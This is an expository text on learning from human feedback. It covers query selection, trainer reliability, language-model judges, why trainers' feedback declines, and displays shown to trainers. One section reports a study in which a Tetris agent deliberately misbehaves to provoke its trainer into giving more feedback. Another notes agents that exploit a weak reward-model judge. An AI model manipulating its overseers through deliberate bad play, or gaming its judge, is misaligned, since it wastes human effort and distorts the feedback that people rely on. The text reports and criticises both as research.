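When labels are limited, a developer can try to ask only questions whose answers the agent will learn from. In query selection, the program repeatedly estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each candidate pair, asks the trainer about the pair whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most, and updates the reward model with the answer.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on different random samples of the labels and see where their predictions differ. Suppose three models each predict how likely the trainer is to prefer clip A over clip B in three candidate pairs. For the first pair, they give probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. For the second, all three give 50%, and for the third, all three give 96%. The answer about the third pair is almost certain in advance. The answer about the second is unpredictable,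 but it can't help show which model is right, because all three make the same prediction. The program should ask about the first pair, because only that answer can help distinguish between the models. If they were equally credible before and the trainer prefers clip A, Bayes' rule raises the credibility of the first model to 60% and lowers that of the last to 7%.

Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it produced worse agents than choosing questions at random. A simpler method uses a single model and picks pairs with predictions near 50%, but it cannot distinguish pairs that are close in quality from pairs for which the model has no relevant training data.

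In B-Pref, both methods beat random questions on the harder walking task. They also led to more ties, so the reward model learned more from fewer clear preferences. Choosing clips as different from one another as possible did no better than random choice and took longer. Lee and colleagues also tried asking more of the questions early or late in training, but neither schedule did much better than spreading them evenly.

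*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that choosing questions by uncertainty often seems to work better than choosing them at random, but it lists other things that matter. If the program picks many questions at once, they may be nearly identical. Questions about behaviour the current agent no longer shows waste the trainer's time. Some questions are harder to answer than others.

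The best method for choosing questions can change as labels accumulate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compared several methods on stored preference labels for language model answers, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Choosing questions by uncertainty improved results slowly at first, probably because uncertainty estimates are poor when the model has few labels. D-optimal design, which spreads the comparisons over the features to narrow down all the weights together, did well at first but then improved little. A rule that combines the two criteria did best.

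### Ranking a fixed set of items

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested query selection without an agent. They gave each of 100 items a hidden value, and a program compared the items in pairs. The program declared a tie a third of the time when the values were equal, and less often as the gap between them grew. Otherwise it usually chose the better item, with probabilities set by a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each selection method had to estimate the hidden values from the program's answers.

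Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, works like a chess tournament in which players meet opponents of similar strength. If p is the estimated probability that one item will beat another, the method prioritizes pairs with a high p × (1 − p). This product, which also determines the precision of an estimated reward gap, is largest when the two items seem equally good. The tournament ends when no informative pairs are left, which took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average over 100 repetitions. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to give better estimates than Swiss InfoGain, so random choice is good enough with a budget that large.

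The saving applies to ranking items that the trainer has already compared. A reward model must also predict judgements of new answers, which this experiment did not test. The program's answers also followed nearly the same formula that the rating methods assume, and people's answers may fit it less closely. A developer can prepare random pairs in advance, but with the tournament must wait for the results of each round before choosing the next pairs.

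### Trainers of mixed reliability

The trainers in a group may differ in accuracy, and some may be wrong more often than right. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four trainers who marked single actions as right or wrong and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The correct answers came from an agent the researchers had trained beforehand. The new agent learned from the trainers' marks and from the ordinary programmed reward.

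The agent weights each judgement by the trainer's reliability C. An approval multiplies the odds that the action is the best one by C/(1 − C), and a disapproval divides them by the same number. Approval from the 90% trainer multiplies the odds by 9, and approval from the 60% trainer multiplies them by 1.5. For the 30% trainer the factor is 0.43, so approval from that trainer counts against the action. If all four approve, the odds rise by a factor of about 23. A majority vote would give all four equal weight.

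The agent does not know how reliable each trainer is, so it estimates this from how often the trainer agrees with the answers that currently seem right, much like the method of Khetan and colleagues. In a separate test, Erskine and colleagues compared this agent with one that assumed a reliability of 80%, while the true value was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. The fixed assumption worked best when it was correct and badly when it was not. The agent that estimated reliability did well at every level.

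After each game, the agent asked about the actions it was least sure of. In a small version of Pac-Man, its learning score, which is higher for faster learning and better final play, was 661, compared with 632 for random questions and 547 without feedback. In Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering passengers, the two ways of choosing questions scored almost the same (210 and 209), against 201 without feedback. In Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling through the ice, asking about uncertain actions helped little on an open map (34.8 against 32.9) but more on a map with several unavoidable bottlenecks (26.4 against 19.1).

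Erskine and colleagues suggest that open maps have many good routes, so the agent is unsure which action is best because several are about equally good, and the trainer's answer changes little. The answer matters more at a bottleneck, where there may be only one right action.

They also tested the method on a simulator of blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, where the agent decides when to give insulin and how much. A simulated adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 60.6% of the time without feedback, 80.4% with random questions and 88.6% with chosen ones. For a simulated child, the figures were 36.7%, 49.5% and 54.4%. In both cases, feedback from random questions was enough to produce most of the improvement. The researchers have not yet tried the method with human trainers, whose mistakes may be less independent than those of the four programs.

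### Labels from language models

Written answers usually have no programmed reward from which to build a simulated trainer, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. This makes large tests affordable, but researchers don't set the judge's error rate, and its mistakes may follow a pattern.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. A reward model predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule used both to pick two answers. A large language model then scored the two answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. After each batch, the reward model learned from the new labels. The researchers used the finished datasets to fine-tune a language model by direct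 preference optimisation and, separately, to train a new reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that seems possible (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
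| Always a large model's answer over a small model's, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first column averages four tests. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Asking the most uncertain question was therefore worse than random choice for fine-tuning and no better for reward models. Rules for selecting pairs with a large difference in quality did much better. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

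This may be compatible with the theory that lopsided pairs are the least informative, because that theory is about measuring a reward gap precisely. Direct preference optimisation makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap gives a clearer signal for this. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the benchmark scores from the full original dataset. Random pairs worked well for them, which suggests that reward models benefit from variety. Random pairs also did well with two other fine-tuning methods, but only in large datasets.

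In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no advantage in choosing questions by a rule rather than at random. They fine-tuned four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with labels from several reward models and from GPT-5 models. Their rule selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap between them. Models trained this way did not consistently win more comparisons than those trained on random choices, and each round took about 20 times as long. One likely reason for the difference from *ActiveUltraFeedback* is that all the answers came from the model being trained, so there were fewer large gaps than among the answers of the 30 different models in that study.

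Choosing the pairs did help the weakest model in harmlessness training. When one of the reward models labelled random pairs, some runs collapsed and accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points on average, whereas with chosen pairs accuracy stayed about the same. The source of the labels mattered too. Some agents trained on labels from the weakest reward model won more than 90% of comparisons judged by that model, while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10 points.

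### What programs leave out

A simulated trainer of the B-Pref kind bases its answers on the true reward, which people never see. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels for two datasets from a task with a simulated robot hand and found that 60% and 55% of them contradicted the programmed reward. Guessing would give 50%, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation, and the annotators may have been judging something other than what the reward measures. Instructions can change what people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one group practised judging clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Their labels led to near-optimal agents more often than those of an untrained group.

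Every question is also equally easy for a program. Query selection tends to pick options that are hard to tell apart, as the extra ties in B-Pref show, and a person may take longer to judge these or start to guess. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, and chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. A method that needs a third fewer questions may save no human time if the remaining ones take 50% longer to answer.

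Unless a researcher programs it to tire or lose interest, a simulated trainer answers as accurately at the end as at the start, and gives exactly as many answers as the budget allows. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study worked at uneven rates, and one departed from the schedule so much that the agent's progress on one robotics task became irregular. A researcher can program a simulated trainer to become distracted, as in one simulation of Tetris trainers, but must decide in advance how quickly its attention fades. A simulated trainer also does not react to what is on the screen, so only an experiment with people can show whether displaying the agent's score would persuade them to train for longer.

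## Experiments on how often trainers give feedback

Unlike most simulated trainers, people usually give a lot of feedback at the start of training and much less later, which leaves a TAMER agent with few new examples to learn from. Several researchers have studied why this happens, and whether an agent can get more feedback from people and learn more as a result.

### Cobot, an agent in a chat room

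An early record of the decline comes from LambdaMOO, an online community whose members chat and act out scenes by typing. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that spent most of its time in a busy public room there. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could raise a topic of conversation in four ways, start two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which one user announces an opinion and others join in), comment on the mood in the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent. Any user could reward or punish the latest action by typing a command. Gestures such as a hug or a spank also counted as feedback, but with less weight.

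Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. This feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments and only 15 gave 50 or more. The most active trainer, User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of the people in the room. Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn any clear preference. For User M, who liked roll calls, Cobot learned to start one 99% of the time, compared with 22% for an agent that picks at random. User S, who gave 69 rewards and punishments, preferred comments on the mood in the room, and the probability of such a comment rose from 11% to 38%.

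Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, and so did the total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike. Feedback fell even from Users M and S, whose wishes Cobot had learned to follow. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Tastes change, and in a community that values novelty, a popular feature can become an irritation. Satisfied users also stop responding because they see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a falling average reward would mean that the agent was getting worse, but the researchers concluded that it is a poor measure of success for an agent that learns from people in this way.

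### Possible causes of the decline

A trainer can stop pressing keys for several reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | When feedback should fall | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Once the agent does what the trainer wants | Bad behaviour |
| Boredom | As the task becomes familiar, however well the agent does | Something new |
| Fatigue | After a lot of judging | A break |
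| No visible change in the agent | Once learning has levelled off, even at a low level | A sign that feedback has an effect again |

Cobot's record makes fatigue unlikely, at least for User M, who gave about four judgements a day. The record can't separate the other causes, because by the time Cobot started roll calls 99% of the time for User M, it was doing what User M wanted, had little left to learn, and had become repetitive. Feedback would also fall if the two users visited less often, which the paper does not rule out.

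Isbell and colleagues expected users to lose interest quickly unless they could see that their training had an effect. This was one reason they had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately, since a single user's feedback then changes its behaviour faster. They had no comparison group without separate learning, so they could not measure how much it helped.

One way to separate the causes of a decline in feedback is to keep the agent's behaviour the same whatever the trainer does. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) did this for a different purpose in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*. They showed people recordings of a robot arm trying to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. Each person judged ten attempts in about 20 minutes, pressing one button for good moves and another for bad ones. About half of the 22 people in the analysis did not respond to every move.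 A recording can't improve in response to feedback, so a decline in feedback during such a session would suggest boredom or fatigue rather than successful teaching. But Huang and colleagues compared people with one another and left changes within a person to later work.

One of their participants did describe tolerating failed catches at first, then giving more negative feedback once the robot seemed better at catching, to push it to catch faster. So trainers do not always give less feedback as the robot improves, and can instead become stricter.

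In a separate test with a simulated trainer, Huang and colleagues reduced the share of actions that received feedback and changed nothing else. The agent, which was learning to play Taxi, improved more slowly.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour

Trainers may also give less feedback because they judge each action against what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers had seen trainers gradually give less feedback, which could be explained by either this way of judging or fatigue. The "policy" in the title is the agent's current way of choosing actions.

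The researchers tested the habit on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step the dog took, they set a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels included treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three.

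The dog was not really learning. In the first two runs it behaved as described. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants responded to the first step of this detour as follows:

| The dog's first two runs | Mean response | Median response |
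|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog's earlier behavior had been bad, and to punish the same step if it had been alright or good. The bad group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage* of an action:

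advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent now does in that situation

Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the agent chooses the good action 20% of the time, its average is 0.2, and the good action's advantage is 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. The advantage falls to 0.1 when the agent chooses the good action 90% of the time, and to 0 when it always does. A trainer whose feedback followed this formula would gradually stop praising a learned action, even if she wasn't bored or tired. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this strategy useful because it saves the trainer effort and she doesn't have to decide when training is over.

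The dog experiment supports only part of this account. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, yet people in the alright group clearly punished it. They had seen the dog ignore their feedback in two earlier runs, which may have annoyed them. The formula also predicts the harshest response in the good group, where the detour was a step backwards, but that group's average response was slightly milder than the alright group's. Because participants had to set the slider after every step, the experiment measured whether they approved, but not how often they would have responded if feedback had been optional.

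### When weaker praise undoes learning

This habit matters for the choice of learning method because it can make a TAMER agent abandon an action that the trainer has just praised. TAMER treats each reward as a target for its prediction. Suppose a trainer at first pressed the positive key several times for each good action, so that the agent now predicts 2.1 for staying still and 2.0 for moving forward. The agent stays still, and the trainer, who now takes this for granted, presses the key only once. The error is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. With a single feature of size 1 and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for staying still falls to 1.99, so the agent will move forward next time. If the trainer had given no feedback, TAMER would have made no update.

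MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing so, it moved forward.

Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no prediction of reward. It adjusts the agent's action probabilities directly:

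change in a parameter = α × f × (rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises with that parameter)

Here f is the trainer's feedback and α is a step size. Any positive f makes the action more likely, even if f is smaller than last time, and an f of zero changes nothing. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so the result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare with ordinary users.

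### Teaching compared with critiquing

Knox and colleagues examined the satisfaction explanation with people training a Tetris agent. They suspected that teachers "satisfice", meaning they settle for a good enough result and give much less feedback once the agent plays reasonably well. If so, people who critiqued the agent without knowing they were teaching it might keep giving feedback and end up with a better agent. Some of the researchers expected the opposite, because teachers might be more engaged than critics.

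The participants were undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent would learn from their feedback and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. Both groups actually trained live TAMER agents in the same way. Everyone in the analysis trained for at least 720 time steps, so the researchers divided the first 720 steps into nine 80-step intervals and compared the groups' feedback frequency and their agents' offline performance.

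They found no significant difference in either. The frequencies also did not change differently over time in the two groups. A difference would be expected if teachers stopped because they considered the job done while critics carried on. Critics can also lose interest in a recording that is going well, so the experiment does not rule out satisfaction as a cause of the decline. But it does not support the idea that feedback declines more when people know they are teaching.

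A non-significant result can be due to having too few participants, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how much better the data fit no difference than a range of possible differences. The factor was 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance at the end of training. Researchers commonly regard a factor above 3 as substantial evidence. If "no difference" and "some difference" seemed equally likely beforehand, these factors would raise the probability of no difference to 82% and 81%.

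The experiment by Knox and colleagues makes a large effect of the trainer's role unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one. With groups of 27 and 30, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. The Bayes factor also depends on which differences are assumed to be plausible, and the default assumption they used includes many large ones.

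Both groups gave feedback very often, which left little room to increase it. So the researchers changed the instructions for their next experiment. They had first told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and now told them to press it if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent. The new always-greedy group gave feedback less often than the earlier teaching group, even though both trained the same kind of agent. People were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, but the difference suggests that a few words of instruction can influence how often people give feedback.

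### An agent that plays worse when feedback drops

In the second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to increase the frequency of feedback by changing the agent's behaviour. If the trainer went quiet, the agent chose placements that it predicted she would dislike, which the researchers call "misbehavior". An ordinary learning agent may also choose an action it considers inferior, but it does so to learn more about that action. Misbehavior was instead meant to make the trainer respond more often, which Knox and colleagues hoped would give the agent more examples to learn from and so improve its play.

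The agent needed a measure of how often the trainer had responded recently. It kept two running totals, both starting at zero, and updated them at every time step:

a ← 0.2 × a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2 × a if she did not

b ← 0.2 × b + 1

frequency = a / b

If the trainer responds to every placement, a and b are always equal and the frequency is 1. After a number of steps, a and b settle at 1.25.

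| Feedback on this step | a | b | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, as on all earlier steps | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| No | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| No | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| Yes | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

A single missed step lowers the measure from 1 to 0.2, and a single key press restores most of it. For a trainer who responds to every second placement, the measure would swing between 0.83 and 0.17. The agent therefore reacted almost entirely to the latest placement, and it reacted the same way whether the trainer was silent because she had lost interest or because she was satisfied.

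The agent ranked all the legal placements by predicted reward and picked out five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the one in the middle and the worst. It then chose one of the five at random, with probabilities that generally shifted towards the worse placements as the frequency fell.

Knox and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. In the greedy group (19 people), the agent always chose the placement with the highest predicted reward. In the reactive group (30 people), the agent played badly when its trainer gave little feedback. In the yoked group (also 30 people), the agent's bad play depended instead on the feedback frequency of a paired trainer in the reactive group. Yoked trainers saw a similar amount of bad play, but its timing did not depend on their own feedback. If reactive trainers gave more feedback than yoked ones, the timing of the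 bad play would be the likely reason. If both groups gave more than the greedy group, bad play would be enough to increase feedback, regardless of when it occurred.

The always-greedy agents learned best, doing better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked agents (p = 0.024), which did not differ significantly from each other. All the agents played greedily in the offline tests, so the gap came from what they had learned and not from deliberate mistakes during testing. The researchers had expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and train the best agents, but feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups.

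The scores fell into two clusters. After nine intervals, 23 of the 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100. Only two cleared between 5 and 20. A group's average score therefore depended heavily on how many of its agents failed altogether.

### The successful trainers

Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with successful trainers only, arguing that a trainer can't notice misbehaviour in an agent that plays badly anyway. They kept people whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game on average, a threshold in the gap between the two clusters, and used data from the third interval onwards. If they removed a reactive or yoked trainer, they also removed that person's partner. This left 10 people in the reactive group, 16 in the greedy group and 10 in the yoked group.

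In this subset, the reactive group gave feedback most often, but its advantage over the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). A second analysis also narrowly missed significance because the confidence intervals overlapped slightly, with an upper limit of 0.83 for the greedy group's frequency and a lower limit of 0.82 for the reactive group's. Knox and colleagues expected that the difference would be significant with more participants. They also describe the result as the first causal evidence that misbehaviour gets a teacher's attention, since studies of preschool classrooms had been only correlational.

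The subset does not support such a strong causal claim. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the researchers chose the successful trainers after the agents' behaviour had affected who succeeded. In the greedy group, 16 of 19 people (84%) qualified. In the other two groups, 10 of the 30 pairs remained, which corresponds to a success rate of about 58% per person if partners succeeded independently. The people who succeeded despite a misbehaving agent may have been unusually persistent from the start.

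The problem is worse in the reactive group, because trainers there could prevent the misbehaviour by responding often. This could produce a difference between the groups even if misbehaviour never changed anyone's feedback. Suppose, for example, that each group has 20 trainers, ten of whom respond to 90% of placements and ten to 50%. In the greedy group, eight of each kind succeed, so the successful trainers respond to 70% of placements on average. In the reactive group, the trainers who respond less often see much more bad play, and only two of them succeed, along with eight of those who respond more often. The average among the successful trainers is then 82%, which is 12 points higher only because more of the trainers who respond less often failed and were left out of the comparison.

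Misbehaviour may still have made some people respond more. A later experiment could test this by having every agent play greedily at first, selecting the successful trainers, and then assigning them to groups at random.

### Why the misbehaving agents learned less

In the full sample, the misbehaving agents learned less from feedback than the greedy ones did, although they did not get significantly less of it. Knox and colleagues offer two explanations.

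The first explanation is that the feedback concerned the wrong placements. To play well, an agent has to tell the best placement from the second best. A greedy agent keeps trying placements it ranks highly, so the trainer's feedback helps it compare them. A misbehaving agent also gets feedback on mediocre and terrible placements, which it would never choose in a test.

Such feedback can also do harm, because the Tetris agent predicts reward with a weighted sum. Suppose a trainer presses the negative key once for any placement that makes holes, whether it makes one hole or four. If training includes only placements with one hole, the best weight for holes is −1. If it includes equally many placements with one hole and with four, no single weight fits both, and the best compromise is about −0.29. The agent then underestimates how much the trainer dislikes a single hole. If its weight for the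 height of the tallest column is −0.20, as in the earlier example, it will choose to make one hole (−0.29) over raising that column by two (−0.40). With a weight of −1 for holes, it would correctly choose to raise the column. A more flexible predictor could avoid this compromise.

The second explanation is that the trainers' judgements got worse. An agent that does not act on what it has learned may frustrate trainers, who might then punish it indiscriminately or stop judging carefully. More key presses would not help if they reflected irritation rather than the quality of the placement.

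Knox and colleagues proposed a way to separate these explanations using the recorded data. A researcher would keep the placements on which each trainer gave feedback, replace the human rewards with rewards from one fixed rule, and retrain the agents. All the agents would then have equally good labels. If the greedy agents still did better, the choice of placements would explain at least part of the difference. If their advantage disappeared, the human judgements would be the more likely cause. The test needs a rule that scores Tetris placements reasonably well, and they left it to future work.

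### Deceiving or manipulating trainers

Both experiments bear on whether designers should influence trainers without their knowledge. If critics had trained better agents than teachers, designers would have had a reason to lie to people about their role. Knox and colleagues found no such benefit and concluded that "honesty is still the best policy". They also call it ethically questionable to deceive trainers to improve performance. The first experiment tested only one deception, so it doesn't show whether others would improve performance.

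Deliberate bad play is a less obvious kind of manipulation. A trainer who is unaware of it may think the agent has failed to learn, and spend time correcting deliberate mistakes. Knox and colleagues warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not necessarily do so, because additional training takes human effort. They suggest, as one alternative, that the agent could ask for help only when it is unsure what to do. Li and colleagues looked for ways to get more and better feedback without bad play, through behaviour outside the task such as displaying information about the agent.

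## An experiment with displays of the agent's uncertainty and performance

A TAMER trainer normally sees only the Tetris board and the agent's placements, so she has to work out for herself whether her feedback is helping and which boards the agent has not yet learned to handle. Li and colleagues tested whether people would train longer and better if a graph above the board showed either the agent's performance or its uncertainty. They were thinking of a classroom, where a pupil's questions help the teacher decide what to explain next.

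Li and colleagues reported the experiment in a 2013 conference paper and again in a journal article, which adds a simulation. One group of trainers saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, another saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared, and a control group saw no graph. The researchers predicted that both graphs would lead to longer training, more feedback and better agents. Trainers who saw either graph trained longer and pressed the keys more often. The uncertainty group gave by far the most feedback, but its agents had the lowest average score.

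### What the trainers saw

All three groups trained the same kind of agent. The screen flashed blue after a reward and red after a punishment. Trainers could pause the game and change how fast the pieces fell.

In the performance display, each bar stood for one game, and its height showed the number of lines cleared. The bar for the current game was pink and grew as the agent cleared lines, while the bars for earlier games were dark blue. The vertical axis was labeled "Lines Cleared" and initially ranged from 0 to 10, but expanded as scores rose.

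In the uncertainty display, each bar represented one placement. A pink bar showed the agent's uncertainty before it placed the piece. If the trainer then gave feedback, the program recalculated the uncertainty and drew the new bar in dark blue. The researchers labeled the axis only "high" and "low" because they wanted people to compare the bars rather than read numbers.

Each graph had room for 60 bars before it started again from the left. Li and colleagues made the two graphs look alike so that only the information would differ, but the graphs also updated at different speeds. The uncertainty bar changed after every placement the trainer judged, whereas she might have to wait a whole game to see from the performance bars whether her feedback had helped. The learning algorithm used neither number, so the graphs could affect an agent only by changing what its trainer did.

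### How the uncertainty bar works

The uncertainty measure is high if the current board differs greatly from the boards on which the trainer has already given feedback. The program describes each board by the 46 Tetris features and calculates its distance d from every judged board. To do this, it squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It then combines the three smallest distances, with the most weight on the nearest board:

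U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

Suppose the three nearest judged boards are at distances 2, 4 and 6. The uncertainty is 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.2. If the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the set of judged boards at distance 0. The three smallest distances are now 0, 2 and 4, so the uncertainty falls to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2.

The formula does not include the reward, so a careless key press lowers the bar as much as a careful one. The value falls to 1.2 whether the trainer rewards a good placement, punishes it by mistake or presses a key without looking.

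Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to bring in as much feedback as possible, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated ones exist. It has weaknesses as a guide to what the agent needs to learn. It compares boards rather than placements, so it can't show whether the agent can tell the best placement on a board from the second best. It also has no natural end point, because almost every new board is some distance from the judged ones, even when the agent's weights have stopped improving.

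The measure also exaggerates differences between tall stacks, because 23 of the 46 features are squares of the others. For example, if a column is 2 rows high on one board and 4 on another, the squares are 4 and 16, and the distance based on only that column's height and its square is √(2² + 12²) = 12.2. If the heights are 12 and 14, the squares are 144 and 196, and the distance is √(2² + 52²) = 52.0, more than four times as large for the same two-row difference. The bar therefore tends to be highest when the stack is tall, whether or not judging such boards would teach the agent much.

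Selecting queries with several reward models avoids some of these problems, because an unusual board has low priority if the models already agree about it.

### Participants

The researchers recruited 70 people through email, a Facebook page, flyers and posters. Participants were between 19 and 63 years old and came from more than ten countries. Some had a background in AI, and at least eight could not program. The researchers instructed everyone to train an agent to play Tetris by giving positive and negative feedback, and explained the graph to those who would see one. Participants trained their agents online, wherever and as often as they liked, over seven days. This makes the experiment a better test of voluntary engagement than a fixed-length laboratory session, but the researchers could not see what else participants were doing while training.

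Li and colleagues divided the 70 people evenly and at random among the three groups, then excluded 19 of them. Some had registered but never started, and others had used the wrong ID when they came back and so trained more than one agent. The analysis covers 16 people in the control group, 19 in the uncertainty group and 16 in the performance group.

Excluding this many people can weaken the random assignment. Each group must have started with 23 or 24 people, so the control and performance groups each lost seven or eight and the uncertainty group lost four or five. Excluding people who never started probably does little harm if they had not yet seen the graph. Excluding people who returned with the wrong ID is a bigger problem, because they were among the more engaged trainers and a graph may influence who returns. Neither paper reports how many of the 19 were in each category.

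### Longer training and more feedback

The increases below compare each group's average with the control group's. The p values come from one-tailed tests, which test only for an increase.

| Measure | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | +220% (p < 0.02) | +128% (p = 0.05) |
| Time steps trained | +565% (p < 0.01) | +274% (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | +165% (p = 0.034) | +390% (p = 0.016) |

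These percentages come from the conference paper. The journal article reports the same results in phrases such as "2.2 times more" time, which are easy to misread because an increase of 220% means 3.2 times as much. Trainers in both display groups also gave feedback on significantly more time steps than the control group did, so the additional presses were not all repeats for the same placements.

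A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that a graph discourages people, would double the p values. The results for the uncertainty group's training time (0.10) and time steps (0.15) and the performance group's key presses (0.07) would then not be significant at the usual 5% level. The performance group's longer training and the uncertainty group's additional key presses would remain significant.

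A few very persistent trainers probably account for much of the increase in time steps. All the control trainers had stopped by step 2,800, but the longest training in the study lasted about 20,000 steps. In a group of 16 or 19, one person who trains that long adds more than 1,000 steps to the average.

The groups that saw the two graphs trained their agents differently. The performance group trained for 6.65 times as many steps as the control group but made only 2.65 times as many key presses, or about 60% fewer per step. The uncertainty group made about 31% more presses per step than the control group. The performance group's steps also increased about twice as much as its training time, which suggests that many of its trainers sped up the game, plausibly because they wanted to see the next score. Some of the group's longer training was therefore spent watching the agent rather than teaching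 it.

Feedback declined in all three groups, but most slowly in the uncertainty group, some of whose members were still giving feedback after 6,000 steps. The uncertainty display was therefore better than the performance display at keeping trainers engaged. However, the extra feedback came after the agents had stopped improving. According to Li and colleagues, all the improvement took place in the first 600 steps, perhaps because of the limits of TAMER's learning rule.

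### The agents' scores

In offline tests at the end of training, the control group's agents cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game. The performance group's agents cleared 1,241.8 (34% more), and the uncertainty group's cleared 645.1 (30% fewer).

Neither difference from the control group is statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance group and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty group). Differences of this size would be common with groups this small even if the graphs had no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but still write that the performance display "led to substantially better agent performance" and that the uncertainty display led to worse performance, which are firmer claims than the data support.

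The p value for the uncertainty group needs a further correction. The printed 0.24 appears to come from a one-tailed test for a decline, but the researchers had predicted that both graphs would improve the agents. Because the uncertainty group did worse, a one-tailed test of that prediction would give a p value of about 0.76. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.54 for the performance group and 0.48 for the uncertainty group.

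The t values printed beside the p values can't be used to work out the size of the effects, because they are the thresholds a result would have to exceed to be significant at the 5% level. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, so a larger one means stronger evidence of a difference. For the scores, the papers print t values of 1.70 with 30 degrees of freedom (the number of agents in the two groups minus two) and 1.69 with 33. These match the thresholds of 1.697 and 1.692 in the University of West Florida's *Critical Values for Student's t Distribution*. If 1.70 were the actual result, the one-tailed p would be 0.05, not 0.27. The t values printed for training time and feedback also match the table's thresholds.

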